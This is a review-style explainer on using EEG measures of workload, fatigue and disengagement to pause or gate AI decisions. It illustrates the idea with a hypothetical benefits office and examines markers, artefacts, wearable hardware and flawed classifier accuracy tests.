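# Using EEG measures of workload and disengagement to pause or gate AI decisions: evidence and limits

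## What an EEG gate is and why people propose one

An EEG gate is a rule that pauses, delays or reroutes a machine's decision when brain recordings suggest that the person supervising the machine is unfit to do so. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have long tried to measure workload and drowsiness with EEG, often in pilots and drivers, and some now want to use it where people work with AI systems.

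Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims, and an official wearing an EEG headset reviews each decision before the letter goes out. Once a second, software uses the last few seconds of signal to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that the official is overloaded or has stopped paying attention. When the score passes 0.8, the system holds its next decision until the score falls or a colleague takes over.

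That hold prevents a wrong refusal only if every step from signal to outcome works. The electrodes have to pick up brain activity rather than blinks and jaw muscles. The software has to estimate the official's state correctly from that signal. Officials in that state have to miss more of the AI system's errors than they otherwise would. Holding the decision has to improve the review, not just delay it, and fewer wrong letters have to reach claimants as a result. Each step needs its own evidence. Distinguishing hard arithmetic from easy arithmetic in a laboratory does not show that the same software can detect when an official will miss a wrong refusal. Even if it could detect poor supervision perfectly, a pause might not be the right response.

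NeuroChat is a tutoring chatbot that adjusts the difficulty and tone of its answers to an EEG estimate of the learner's engagement. Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 24 people use both NeuroChat and an ordinary chatbot. Engagement was higher with NeuroChat, both on the EEG measure and in the learners' own reports, but short-term learning did not differ significantly. With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in learning, so it is weak evidence that the adaptation is useless. It is better evidence that an outcome such as learning should not be inferred from a mental state such as engagement.

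### The states a gate might look for

A passive brain-computer interface estimates a person's mental state from brain signals while the person does something else. Unlike the brain-computer interfaces most people think of, it doesn't require the user to control it deliberately, for example by imagining a hand movement to move a cursor. An EEG gate is a passive brain-computer interface with a rule for acting on that estimate.

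Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Disengagement is the withdrawal of attention from the task through boredom, mind wandering or giving up effort. Fatigue is reduced capacity after long effort or lost sleep, while drowsiness is the tendency to fall asleep. These states overlap in practice but are distinct. A well-rested official can be bored within ten minutes, and a surgeon at the end of a night shift may be exhausted but still fully engaged. People can also do an easy task attentively, so low workload does not imply disengagement. Overload can lead to disengagement when someone gives up.

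Overload and boredom need different remedies. Holding a decision gives an overloaded official time to catch up, but it leaves a bored official with even less to do. A gate that combines the two states into one score could therefore detect a real problem and still respond in the wrong way.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Most of the evidence on such systems consists of accuracy figures, which are easy to misread. Suppose observers who can't see the EEG watch the official for 1,000 ten-second periods and judge the official impaired in 100 of them. The counts below are invented.

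| Observers' judgement | Gate flags | Gate does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Fit to supervise | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of impaired periods that the gate flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. Specificity is the share of unimpaired periods that it does not flag, 720 out of 900, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all periods that it classifies correctly, 790 out of 1,000, or 79%. A gate that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90%, because the official is unimpaired in 900 of the 1,000 periods. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this imbalance. It is 75% for the first gate and 50% for the one that never flags anything.

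Chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two equally common classes, 33% with three and 20% with five. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) cites an EEG system that sorted the attention of eight people into three levels with an average accuracy of 57%. If the levels were equally common, that is well above chance, but the system was still wrong 43% of the time on average.

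### Why supervisors need help at all

The argument for a gate starts with the problem that people are poor at supervising automation that rarely fails, because they have little to do except wait for a failure. Automation complacency is a drop in vigilance that occurs when someone assumes without good reason that the system is working properly. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself, and so to accept its errors.

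The standard examples come from aviation. In *Keeping pilots in the loop*, Yiu, Ng and colleagues attribute the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 partly to pilots who relied on the autopilot and automatic thrust, failed to monitor the flight profile, and so managed their speed badly. They also cite Air France Flight 447, where the automation disengaged after airspeed readings disagreed and the crew had to take over. Pilots in this position are "out of the loop", meaning they no longer follow the situation well enough to step in. According to Yiu and colleagues, 58% of automation-related aircraft accidents involve this problem.

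Accident reports don't show how often passive monitoring goes well, though, and the early experiments disagreed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed them for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. In one, people who only watched a tracking task were slower to notice a sudden change in the controls than people who were steering. In another, passive monitors of a simulated industrial process reacted more slowly to alarms, but they also had to watch a nature video and answer questions about it, which makes the result harder to interpret. In a third, participants either assigned incoming customers to queues or checked assignments that they believed a computer had made, and they detected wrong assignments better when they only checked. (The "computer" was a replay of their own earlier choices, so they may have recognised some of the hard cases.)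 Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the monitoring deficit might be confined to continuous tracking tasks. If so, the case for a gate would be weaker, since reviewing an AI system's decisions is more like checking queue assignments than like steering.

Later research strengthens the case for this worry. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarizes evidence that reliable automation makes operators complacent when they are handling several tasks. The effect is stronger when workload is higher and when the automation's reliability stays constant. A person may therefore accept an AI system's errors while fully awake, either because they are busy with another task or because they trust the system. EEG measures of drowsiness would miss both cases.

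People who oversee AI also have a large volume of output to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had two exercises with 41 answers each and 20 minutes for both, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops explored what overseers want from an interface and did not establish that tired or frustrated overseers miss more errors.

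Faas and colleagues also adopt a list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. An EEG gate might detect fatigue, which threatens self-control, or disengagement, which is somewhat related to motivation. But a pause won't help an alert official who lacks the knowledge to tell why the AI system refused a claim. So even where the law requires human oversight, a gate could at best secure part of what makes that oversight effective.

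### The origin in adaptive automation

The idea is older than the AI systems people now apply it to. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on a "biocybernetic communication channel" between pilot and aircraft. By around 1990 this work had become part of the research on adaptive automation, which changes how much it does, or what it shows, according to the operator's state or the task.

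Parasuraman and colleagues described four possible triggers for such a change. A critical event could switch the automation on, as when an incoming missile activates the defences. The system could also respond to the pilot's measured workload, to physiological signals such as EEG, or to the predictions of a model of the pilot's performance and intentions. Their main argument for physiological signals is that a supervisor presses few buttons, so behaviour reveals little about what the person is thinking, whereas brain signals arrive continuously. This argument applies almost unchanged to someone reviewing an AI system.

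They acknowledged that brain responses are harder to interpret than reaction times. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds makes sense even to a person who knows little about the task, but a brain response of 15 microvolts means nothing without details of the recording. They added that a useful measure would have to show which capacity is under strain, because a pilot overloaded by visual displays may still cope well with sounds. They also wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated adaptive automation in the laboratory, the simulator or the cockpit.

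Byrne and Parasuraman (1996), in *Psychophysiology and Adaptive Automation*, proposed two uses for physiological measures. Researchers could use them beforehand to learn how different forms of automation affect people, and write better rules for switching. Designers could also feed them into the live system, along with performance measures and models of the operator. They thought the measures might be especially useful against underload, where automation leaves the operator too little to do. They left open how much individual differences and operators' learned responses would interfere with the rules.

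Adaptive automation usually shifts work to the machine when the pilot is overloaded and returns it when the pilot is idle. The gate in the benefits office instead stops the machine, so evidence from adaptive automation applies to it only indirectly. That evidence bears on whether a live EEG signal can usefully steer a machine, but much less on whether holding an AI system's decision is a good idea.

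### Who proposes such systems now

None of the current projects described here quite matches the benefits office. Several share parts of it, and most of these are designs.

Zhang's design would adapt the wording and layout of a language model's replies to the user's mental state. Every second, a classifier would use the last five seconds of EEG and eye-tracking data to identify one of five states: high attention, stable attention, dropping attention, cognitive overload or distraction. The model would receive a different set of instructions for each state. Under overload, it would answer in short bullet points and the interface would suggest a break. The design would not delay any decision until the user recovered.

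Zhang plans to train the classifier on ten students and test the system on twenty, and expects at least 70% accuracy across the five states. There are no results yet. Zhang plans to remove blinks with independent component analysis, which compares signals from several electrodes, but the headset for the user study has only one channel. The study would measure engagement, task performance and perceived workload, but would not directly test whether users catch more of the model's mistakes.

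Cripe (2026), in *A Neuroadaptive Cognitive Deployment Framework for Human–System Integration*, comes closer to a gate, because the design has a threshold. Its central quantity is "cognitive deployability", a person's capacity from moment to moment to activate, sustain, regulate and recover the thinking that a task needs. Cripe writes it as

D(t) = σ(wᵀ(r(t) − θ(b)))

r(t) is a list of features of the live EEG, b describes the person's EEG at rest, and θ(b) gives the personal thresholds derived from b. The weights w set how much each feature counts, and the logistic function σ scales the result to between 0 and 1. The estimated risk of overload rises with task demands and falls as D(t) rises. When the estimated risk exceeds a preset level, the system would simplify the interface, reduce the demands or offer help with the decision.

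Cripe compared resting EEG with cognitive test scores in a clinical sample of 243 adolescents and adults, but has no data on D(t). A resting version of the index correlated with cognitive efficiency at r = 0.20, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people, and had no reliable relation to working memory. Even a much stronger correlation would not be enough for a gate, because it would help rank people against one another at rest, while a gate has to detect when one person at work is doing worse than usual. Cripe leaves testing this to future work. *Cognitive Energy Modeling for Neuroadaptive Human-Machine Systems using EEG and WGAN-GP* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the estimated effort of moving between brain states would control an adaptive system, and likewise presents it as a possible use.

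Two projects deal only with vehicles. Yiu and colleagues propose using EEG to adjust a cockpit's level of automation. They trained their classifier on 24 student pilots who each flew an hour of simulated cruise at three levels of automation, and it reached test accuracies of about 99%. This result concerns estimating state from recorded flights and does not show that changing the automation would have helped the pilots. STEADFAST, a Dutch project on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency responders, explores adjusting the swarm's autonomy to the operator's estimated state, with EEG among the candidate measures. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report from the project's ethics work, Longo (2026) warns that models trained on neurotypical operators may misread others and trigger unnecessary changes.

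*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) tests a system in which EEG affects a language model's output. When the EEG suggests that the user is dissatisfied, the model refines its answer once more. Users reported higher satisfaction on average, but satisfaction is a poor measure of good supervision, because a supervisor who has just accepted a fluent wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

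The proposal closest in purpose to a gate on AI decisions does not use EEG. Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine crew member who must review an AI system's explanations of security alerts. They would estimate the crew member's load from data the vessel already produces, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts, because they regard body-worn sensors as too invasive and fragile for use on watch. Their allocator would combine that estimate with the risk of each case to choose between automatic handling, a spot check, a full review and escalation to shore. When the operator's capacity falls, more cases go through automatically instead of being paused. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this could train the operator to rubber-stamp decisions, so they require later audits and periodic forced reviews. Their central claim is that the vessel's data predict worse human review,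 which they call a hypothesis.

The equipment is further developed than the evidence that it helps. NAFAS ("Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems") is a 48-month project by the German start-up Zander Labs to build a passive brain-computer interface. *Secure Society*, the programme page of the project's funder, the German agency Cyberagentur, lists a budget of 29.85 million euros and four demonstrators to be tested in safety-critical applications. Fraunhofer IDMT's *Mobile EEG for neuroadaptive systems* (2026) reports that the institute has completed its share of the work, which helped to produce a mobile EEG system. The mostly academic literature reviewed here describes no deployed EEG gate on AI decisions, though a company or an army could be running one without having published anything about it.

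## Choosing a mental state and recording it

The designer of a gate for the benefits office has to decide which failure it should catch. The gate needs a measure of workload if officials let wrong refusals through because claims arrive faster than they can read them, or a measure of drowsiness if officials doze off after lunch. For each state, researchers have proposed markers, which are EEG features that tend to change when the state changes.

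Most markers measure rhythms in the voltage at the scalp. This voltage rises and falls at many speeds at once, and software can split it into frequency bands and calculate the power in each, usually in microvolts squared (µV²). The relevant bands are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30). The P300 is a different kind of marker, a single brief wave that follows an event such as an alarm.

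| Marker | Where on the scalp | Usual change | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta power, for workload | Front, near the midline | Rises as the task gets harder | Seconds |
| Alpha power, for workload | Parietal region (upper back of the head) | Falls as the task gets harder | Seconds |
| Engagement index, beta/(alpha + theta) | Centre and parietal region | Falls as the person disengages | Seconds to minutes |
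| Theta and alpha power, for fatigue and drowsiness | Widespread, strongest at the centre | Both rise | Minutes |
| P300 | Centre and parietal region | Shrinks when the person misses the event | About 0.3 seconds after the event |

### Theta and alpha as signs of workload

*EEG measures of cognitive workload*, a meta-analysis, combines 24 studies with 723 participants. On average, higher workload raised theta power by 0.68 standard deviations and beta power by 0.50, and lowered alpha power by 0.25. The abstract describes all three effects as significant, although the interval it prints for alpha runs from −0.45 to 0.04 and so includes zero. (It may have lost a minus sign.)

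An effect size of 0.68 is respectable in a psychology experiment but weak for a gate. If high- and low-workload readings are normally distributed with means 0.68 standard deviations apart, a random high-workload reading exceeds a random low-workload one only about 68% of the time. A gate also has to work from a few seconds of signal, which is noisier than an average over a whole experimental condition.

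Individual experiments depart from the average pattern. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes a study in which a heavier load lowered alpha but left theta unchanged while people memorised material, and raised theta but left alpha unchanged while they tried to recognise it. *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates* reports a multitasking experiment in which high workload raised theta and beta by only about 0.2 standard deviations, and alpha rose at three electrodes instead of falling. Theta has the largest average effect, but it may depend most on the task. In *Continuous decoding of cognitive load from electroencephalography*, models that used alpha or beta activity still worked when the task changed, while models that used theta did much worse.

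Multitasking is probably the closest laboratory match to an official who reviews decisions while answering messages. In *Using theta and alpha band power to assess cognitive workload*, Puma, Matton and colleagues (2018) found that theta and alpha power reached a ceiling when people's performance dropped, which is when an overload gate needs its marker to keep changing. The best performers also had the lowest power in both bands, so the same reading could mean different things in a skilled official and a struggling one. In *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a review of 83 studies, Pušica, Mijović and colleagues (2025) add that band power does not separate intermediate levels of workload precisely. An office would need to detect such a level to pause the AI system before an official became overloaded.

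### The engagement index

Disengagement has a marker of its own, which divides beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power:

E = β/(α + θ)

*AttentivU*, a paper on a biofeedback system for learners, explains why E should fall as a person disengages. Beta power goes with active processing, while alpha and theta go with rest and low alertness. The paper counts 7 to 11 hertz as alpha and 11 to 20 as beta, and other limits would give a different value of E for the same recording. Researchers also call many other formulas engagement indexes, and *Assessment of the Psycho-Emotional State Induced by Open-Skill Sport Activity* compares 37 of them in table tennis players.

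The formula, beta/(alpha + theta), comes from research on adaptive automation. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) let several candidate indices switch a system between modes while people worked with it. A good index should keep the system stable when the switching counteracts changes in engagement (negative feedback) and make it unstable when the switching amplifies them (positive feedback). Beta/(alpha + theta) came closest to this pattern. The test shows that the index responds to changes in the task, but this is only indirect evidence for a gate on AI decisions because it does not show that people with a low index miss errors.

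Suppose the software measures the following powers for the official, in µV². The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Engagement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, routine claim | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Drowsy | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Alert, difficult claim | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Drowsy, jaw clenched | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

A gate that paused the AI system whenever the index fell below 0.45 would pause it for both the drowsy official and the alert official who is working hard. The alert official's index falls because theta rises more than alpha drops. In the last row, jaw muscle tension adds power to the beta band and hides the drowsiness.

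Looking at the bands separately helps somewhat. Researchers also use the ratio of frontal theta to parietal alpha as an index of load. With the same invented numbers, this ratio would be 0.67 for the drowsy official and 1.5 for the busy one. But the ratio also rises when a person actually falls asleep, because theta replaces alpha.

*Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues, 2024) tested the engagement index on 60 people, mostly postgraduate students. They used NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer task that imitates the work of a flight crew. Participants responded to changes on a panel throughout, while the researchers added a radio task, a tank-management task, or both. The last block returned to the panel alone. The index hardly distinguished the levels of demand, and it was unexpectedly high in the dull final block,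 perhaps because people were trying to stay attentive.

A higher index was also associated with slower reactions to the panel. Bjegojević and colleagues suggest that people were engaged in the other tasks at the time. If so, a gate cannot use the index to identify which task a person is engaged in, and an official absorbed in a private message could score as high as one absorbed in a claim. The index did not contribute significantly to predicting missed signals, whereas slow and variable reaction times did. The analysis used averages over blocks of about five and a half minutes, so the index might still track shorter lapses. On this evidence, reaction times would be the better marker, but a supervisor who rarely presses buttons provides few reaction times to measure.

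### One marker, several causes

Theta power rises with mental fatigue as well as with workload. In *The influence of mental fatigue on brain activity*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies, mentally tiring tasks raised theta power by 1.03 standard deviations and alpha power by 0.85. The theta effect is larger than the one for workload, although the two meta-analyses used different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A gate that treated high theta as overload would therefore also respond to fatigue. It would not detect fatigue reliably either, since theta rose with drowsiness in only some people in research cited by Pušica and colleagues.

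Alpha tends to fall with workload and rise with fatigue, so it should help to tell them apart. But the two changes could cancel out in an official who is both tired and overloaded. Electrode position might also help. *Mental State Detection Using Riemannian Geometry on Electroencephalogram Brain Signals* reports the strongest rise in theta over the parietal region rather than the frontal region, and attributes it to fatigue that built up towards the end of the experiment. However, the differences between runs were not statistically significant, and the researchers proposed the fatigue explanation afterwards.

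Alpha can also change for reasons unrelated to workload or disengagement. *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* notes that alpha rises when people relax with their eyes closed, so an official who shuts their eyes to think about a case might look idle. In *Electroencephalography Based Analysis of Working Memory Load and Affective Valence*, unpleasant material and a heavier memory load both lowered parietal alpha, but unpleasant material lowered frontal theta while the heavier load raised it. A distressing claim could therefore look like a complicated one if the headset recorded only alpha.

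The markers can still be useful despite these ambiguities, because an official's own history, the time of day and the number of open cases can make one cause more likely than another. But the estimate then depends partly on that other information, so a designer should check how much the EEG adds.

### The P300 and what a person notices

The P300 is more closely tied to a particular event. Researchers use it to study inattentional deafness, in which a person busy with one task fails to notice a sound. In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (2015), Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues had people do an aviation task under high or low load while ignoring standard tones and reporting deviant ones. According to *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, such studies have found a smaller P300 when people miss the sound.

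The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In *A pBCI to Predict Attentional Error Before it Happens*, ten volunteers wearing dry electrodes flew a real aircraft through a demanding scenario and pressed a button whenever they heard an alarm. They missed 36% of the alarms. Both the P300 and an earlier response, the N100, differed between missed and detected alarms, which suggests that the failure began well before the person would have decided whether to press the button.

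A live gate would have difficulty using this result, because a single response is small compared with the rest of the EEG. As an invented example, if the P300 measured 5 microvolts and the background varied by 15, averaging 25 responses would reduce the background variation to 3 microvolts, since averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of responses. With one alarm every ten seconds, collecting them would take about four minutes. A good classifier can do better by combining electrodes. A weak P300 is also ambiguous, because *Applications of EEG indices for the quantification of human cognitive performance* links it to mental fatigue.

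Reviewing a letter also provides no sharp event like an alarm. The office could add short tones and measure the response to those, but an official can hear every tone and still overlook a wrong refusal. The moment when a decision appears on the screen would be a more relevant event, though it comes before any reading. (Error-related potentials, which may follow when a person notices a mistake, are a separate kind of signal.)

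None of these markers shows whether the official read the AI system's output, understood it or judged it correctly. An official can read a refusal attentively, with moderate theta and low alpha, and agree with it because they misremember the rule. An eye tracker could show whether the official looked at the relevant paragraph. To check understanding and judgement, the office would have to question the official or compare their decisions with known answers.

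### From electrode to estimate

The brain's signal at the scalp is usually no more than tens of microvolts. Wet electrodes use conductive gel or a sponge soaked in salt water to improve contact with the skin. They usually record more steadily, but someone has to apply the gel and wash it out. Dry electrodes press pins or pads directly against the skin. The wearer can put them on without help, but they tend to pick up more interference and to shift when the head moves.

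An amplifier strengthens the signal and a computer samples it several hundred times a second. Filters then remove slow drift and interference from the electricity supply. Albuquerque and colleagues (2022) describe a fairly typical procedure in *Estimating distribution shifts for predicting cross-subject generalization in electroencephalography-based mental workload assessment*. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 45 hertz and calculated band power in four-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by three seconds.

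Window length is a compromise because a one-second window contains only four to eight cycles of theta, too few for a stable power estimate, while a one-minute window could hide a lapse of several seconds. Most of the studies that Pušica and colleagues reviewed used windows shorter than two seconds.

EEG power varies greatly between people, so software usually rescales the features for each person. Albuquerque and colleagues got the best accuracy on new people by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, both calculated from the recordings made during the task. A live gate cannot do exactly this, because it has to act before the later data has been recorded. It would need a calibration recording or a running average, and with a running average, an official's fatigue might gradually come to count as normal.

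Band power also includes non-rhythmic activity. EEG power falls as frequency rises, and a change in how steeply it falls alters measured theta or beta power even if no rhythm has changed. In the doctoral thesis *Measurement Criteria for Neurophysiological Monitoring and Neuroadaptive Interfaces*, Schroeder (2025) found that this non-rhythmic background affects some bands more than others and suggested that it could explain some of the conflicting findings on workload.

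A classifier then turns the features into a score, and most gates would smooth the score so that one bad second did not stop the AI system. Suppose the official's score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the gate averages the last ten scores, one per second, and the threshold is 0.8. The average passes the threshold nine seconds after the jump. The jump itself is delayed while the four-second window fills with data from the new state. The official could approve a routine letter in that time.

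### Eyes, muscles and speech

Electrodes also record electrical activity from outside the brain, called artefacts. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so blinks and glances produce voltages at the forehead that can be several times larger than the EEG. Muscles in the jaw, neck and forehead add activity over a wide range of frequencies, including beta. Speech produces artefacts from jaw and tongue movements as well as from muscle activity.

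All of these can change with the difficulty of the task. On a hard claim, the official may look back and forth between the letter and the evidence, frown, and mutter the figures. A classifier trained on easy and hard claims could rely on the frown and do well in every test where people frown at hard claims. It would then fail for an official who doesn't frown at them, and it might pause the AI system when sunlight on the screen makes an official frown.

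Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, show how large the problem can be. They reanalysed recordings from 12 people who had first alternated between repeated subtraction and relaxing in front of a crosshair, and had then done five other tasks, such as unscrambling words and rotating shapes in their heads. The classifier used theta activity at six electrodes on the forehead and the front of the head. After training on subtraction and rest, it labelled about 91% of the trials in the five new tasks as workload. When the researchers first removed eye activity with independent component analysis, the figure fell to about 66%. (Their published averages, 92% and 71%, also include the subtraction task, where accuracy stayed above 95%.)

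Even before the correction, the higher figure measured only sensitivity, because the five new tasks had no rest condition. A classifier that labelled every trial as workload would have scored 100%. On the more useful comparison between high and low workload, the method averaged 57%, which was not better than chance.

Gallegos Ayala and colleagues had expected eye activity to matter little, because an earlier step that removed extreme values had changed only 1.63% of the data. But that step removed values at least eleven standard deviations from the average, a limit that ordinary eye movements would probably not reach. Independent component analysis can remove some brain activity too, so the fall to 66% does not prove that the whole difference came from the eyes. Even so, the 91% is not a reliable measure of what the brain contributed.

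A classifier can also succeed by using brain activity that has little to do with workload. Pušica and colleagues describe an experiment in which the easy level of the MATB had two subtasks, the medium level three and the hard level four. Only the hard level included radio messages, so the classifier could have recognised listening rather than high workload. This could also happen in an office if officials took more telephone calls on busy days. Pušica and colleagues recommend keeping the same subtasks at every level and changing only how often they occur.

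That design solves the problem of subtasks, but people may still blink or tense their muscles differently when events come faster. Developers can check for this by training a second classifier on eye and muscle signals alone. If the second classifier does as well as the first, they have no evidence that the EEG contributes anything.

### Headsets for everyday use

A gate has to work with equipment that people are willing to wear. As part of a project with 80 participants, Schroeder compared a laboratory system of 64 electrodes with a wearable one of seven sponge electrodes and found that they classified workload about equally well. With either system, accuracy was about 80% to 90% for extreme differences in workload and about 60% for subtle ones, such as low against medium effort in the MATB. Better hardware alone would therefore probably not be enough for a gate that needs to detect small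 changes in workload.

Even simpler devices give some usable signal. *An evaluation of mental workload with frontal EEG* (So, Wong and colleagues, 2017) recorded 20 people with a single wireless channel. Theta rose with difficulty in all four tasks, and a classifier identified the workload level with 65% to 75% accuracy. *Decoding Chess Puzzle Play and Standard Cognitive Tasks for BCI* (Russell, Youkeles and colleagues, 2025) used the MUSE 2, a consumer headset, and distinguished levels of workload within some of its tasks.

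Frontal electrodes are the easiest to wear, but they pick up the most eye activity and record parietal alpha poorly. With a single channel, as in Zhang's planned study, independent component analysis cannot remove the eye activity.

Movement adds further problems. Albuquerque and colleagues analysed recordings from four forehead electrodes on 18 people who did the MATB at low or high workload. Nine ran on a treadmill at 5 kilometres an hour and nine pedalled a static bicycle. When tested on people whose data it had not used in training, the classifier was 70.8% accurate for the treadmill and 56.7% accurate for the bicycle.

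Pušica and colleagues infer from this gap that physical load affects how well EEG can detect workload. That is plausible, but different people used the two machines, and accuracy on the treadmill ranged from 51% for one person to 97% for another. With nine people in each group, individual differences may explain part of the gap. The comparison also had no seated group, so it does not show how much exercise reduces accuracy. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* cites separate research in which results during exercise stayed below those usually reported for people who are not moving. This is probably because the common cleaning methods are designed for blinks and muscle activity, while running produces different artefacts.

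*WAUC*, the paper that introduced the dataset, also reports better results on the treadmill. It uses the area under the curve, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen high-workload period above a randomly chosen low-workload one. For EEG this was 0.92 on the treadmill, 0.80 on the bicycle, and 0.87 with both groups combined. Breathing alone also reached 0.87 for the combined groups. Pušica and colleagues cite several studies in which EEG did better than other bodily signals, so it is not usual for breathing to match it. Still, this result is a reason to test a cheaper sensor before asking officials to wear electrodes.

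Officials mostly sit still, but they would have to wear the headset for a whole working day. Gel and sponges dry out, sweat changes the contact, and the headset shifts each time someone takes it off for a break. Albuquerque and colleagues used sessions of about ten minutes, and Bjegojević and colleagues kept their task under half an hour, so neither study can show how much usable signal would remain after eight hours. Discomfort may limit wear sooner than signal quality does. In *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness*, a flight simulator comparison, researchers fitted solid gels to a dry headset to prevent scalp discomfort, even though participants flew only two landing approaches.

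Thick, tightly curled or braided hair can hold a standard electrode away from the scalp, which weakens the contact and adds noise. If researchers exclude noisy recordings, or if people with such hair do not volunteer, the published accuracy leaves out the people for whom the headset works worst. An employer would then give some officials a less reliable gate than their colleagues. Moving the electrodes to the forehead avoids most of the hair but loses the parietal sites used to measure alpha and the P300.

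## Testing a workload classifier on new days, people and tasks

The benefits office would train its classifier on recordings from a few officials over a few days, then use it on other days, with other officials and probably with other kinds of claim. EEG changes with all of these, so a published accuracy depends heavily on how closely the test data resembled the training data. The same model design has scored 99% on one kind of test and 67% on another.

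### Labelling the training data

To train a classifier, developers cut recordings into windows and label each one, for instance as low or high workload. The software adjusts its internal weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test it on windows not used in training and count how often its output matches the label. An accuracy of 80% means that the output matched the label for 80% of the test windows, but the labels may not describe the person's state.

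Most studies label workload by task difficulty, so every EEG window from the hard block counts as high workload. This method is easy and objective, but a hard task does not always produce a high workload. Pušica and colleagues point out that people who cannot keep up with a task may be doing less mental work than the label implies. An official with twenty years' experience may also find the hard block easy.

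Self-ratings allow for such differences between people. Participants rate their workload after each block, and every window in the block gets that rating. But an official who struggled for one minute of a five-minute block and found the rest easy would give a single rating for all five minutes.

Labels can also come from performance, such as the number of errors. These labels are closest to what a gate needs, since the office wants to know when officials miss wrong refusals. But such misses are rare. Suppose an official reviews 100 claims a day, the AI system wrongly refuses two of them, and the official misses one wrong refusal in five. The office would collect about two misses per official in a five-day week, and only if someone rechecked every refusal. Some of those misses would happen because the official didn't know a rule, which may not show in the EEG.

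### Four ways to divide the data

Developers can divide their recordings into training and test data in four main ways, which Pušica and colleagues rank from least to most demanding:

- A random split scatters the windows of each recording between the training data and the test data.
- A session-independent test uses a recording session or task block from which the classifier saw no data in training.
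- A subject-independent test uses people from whom the classifier saw no data in training.
- A cross-task test trains the classifier on one task and tests it on another.

The session-independent category covers both a second block recorded ten minutes after the first, with the headset still in place, and a recording made a week later. Only the recording made a week later resembles daily use by an official, who puts the headset on again each morning.

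A random split is nearly useless for testing a gate, because in use the classifier never has labelled data from the seconds just before and after the moment it is classifying. Of the 83 studies reviewed by Pušica and colleagues, 37% used a random split.

### How information leaks into the test

Data leakage occurs when the training data contains information about the test data that the classifier would not have in real use. Overlapping windows are the simplest case. The treadmill and bicycle study by Albuquerque and colleagues, for example, used four-second windows that started one second apart, so neighbouring windows shared three of their four seconds. If a random fifth of such windows went into the test data, both neighbours of a test window would also land there only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). About 96% of the test windows would then have a near-copy in the training data with the correct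 label.

Windows recorded a few seconds apart look alike for reasons unrelated to workload, even when they don't overlap, because the gel dries, the cap shifts and the wearer grows sleepy over several minutes. If each workload level occurs in a single block, a classifier can do very well by recognising the block rather than the workload.

STEW is a public data set of EEG recordings from 48 people. Each person rested and then spent two and a half minutes on SIMKAP, a commercial multitasking test in which people match items on two panels while answering spoken questions. Afterwards each person rated the workload of the rest period and of the task from 1 to 9, so the data set has only two workload labels per person.

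Pušica and colleagues cite a study that split the STEW windows at random and reached 98.1% accuracy. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *EEG-TNet*, trained a neural network to sort the recordings into low, medium and high workload. They tested it in five rounds, each on a different continuous fifth of the samples, which is somewhat more careful than testing on scattered windows. Accuracy was still 99.21%. When they tested the same design on people left out of training, accuracy fell to 66.83%. For the simpler choice between rest and task, it fell from 99.82% to 82.78%.

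The first test was too easy even without a random split, because the training and test data came from the same recordings. EEG differs enough between people to identify them. Pušica and colleagues explain that a network could learn to identify a person and then output the rating that person had given. It would still have to distinguish rest from task, but it would not have to distinguish degrees of workload.

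Leakage accounts for only part of the 32-point gap. Head shape, electrode contact and brain activity differ between people, so a classifier trained on an official's own data should have a real advantage over a general one. A fair test of a personal classifier would use data from the same person on another day, but STEW has none because each person took part only once.

Comparing even the 66.83% with a chance level of 33% makes it look better than it is, because the low-workload class in STEW consists mainly of rest periods and is probably much larger than the other two. Fan and colleagues report that an earlier classifier by the creators of the data set was right for 99.54% of low-workload samples, 46.15% of medium ones and 31.07% of high ones, with an overall accuracy of 69%. If these figures all describe the same test, between 43% and 55% of the samples were in the low class, and a classifier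 that always output "low" would have had an accuracy in that range. The earlier classifier's balanced accuracy, the average over the three classes, was only 59%.

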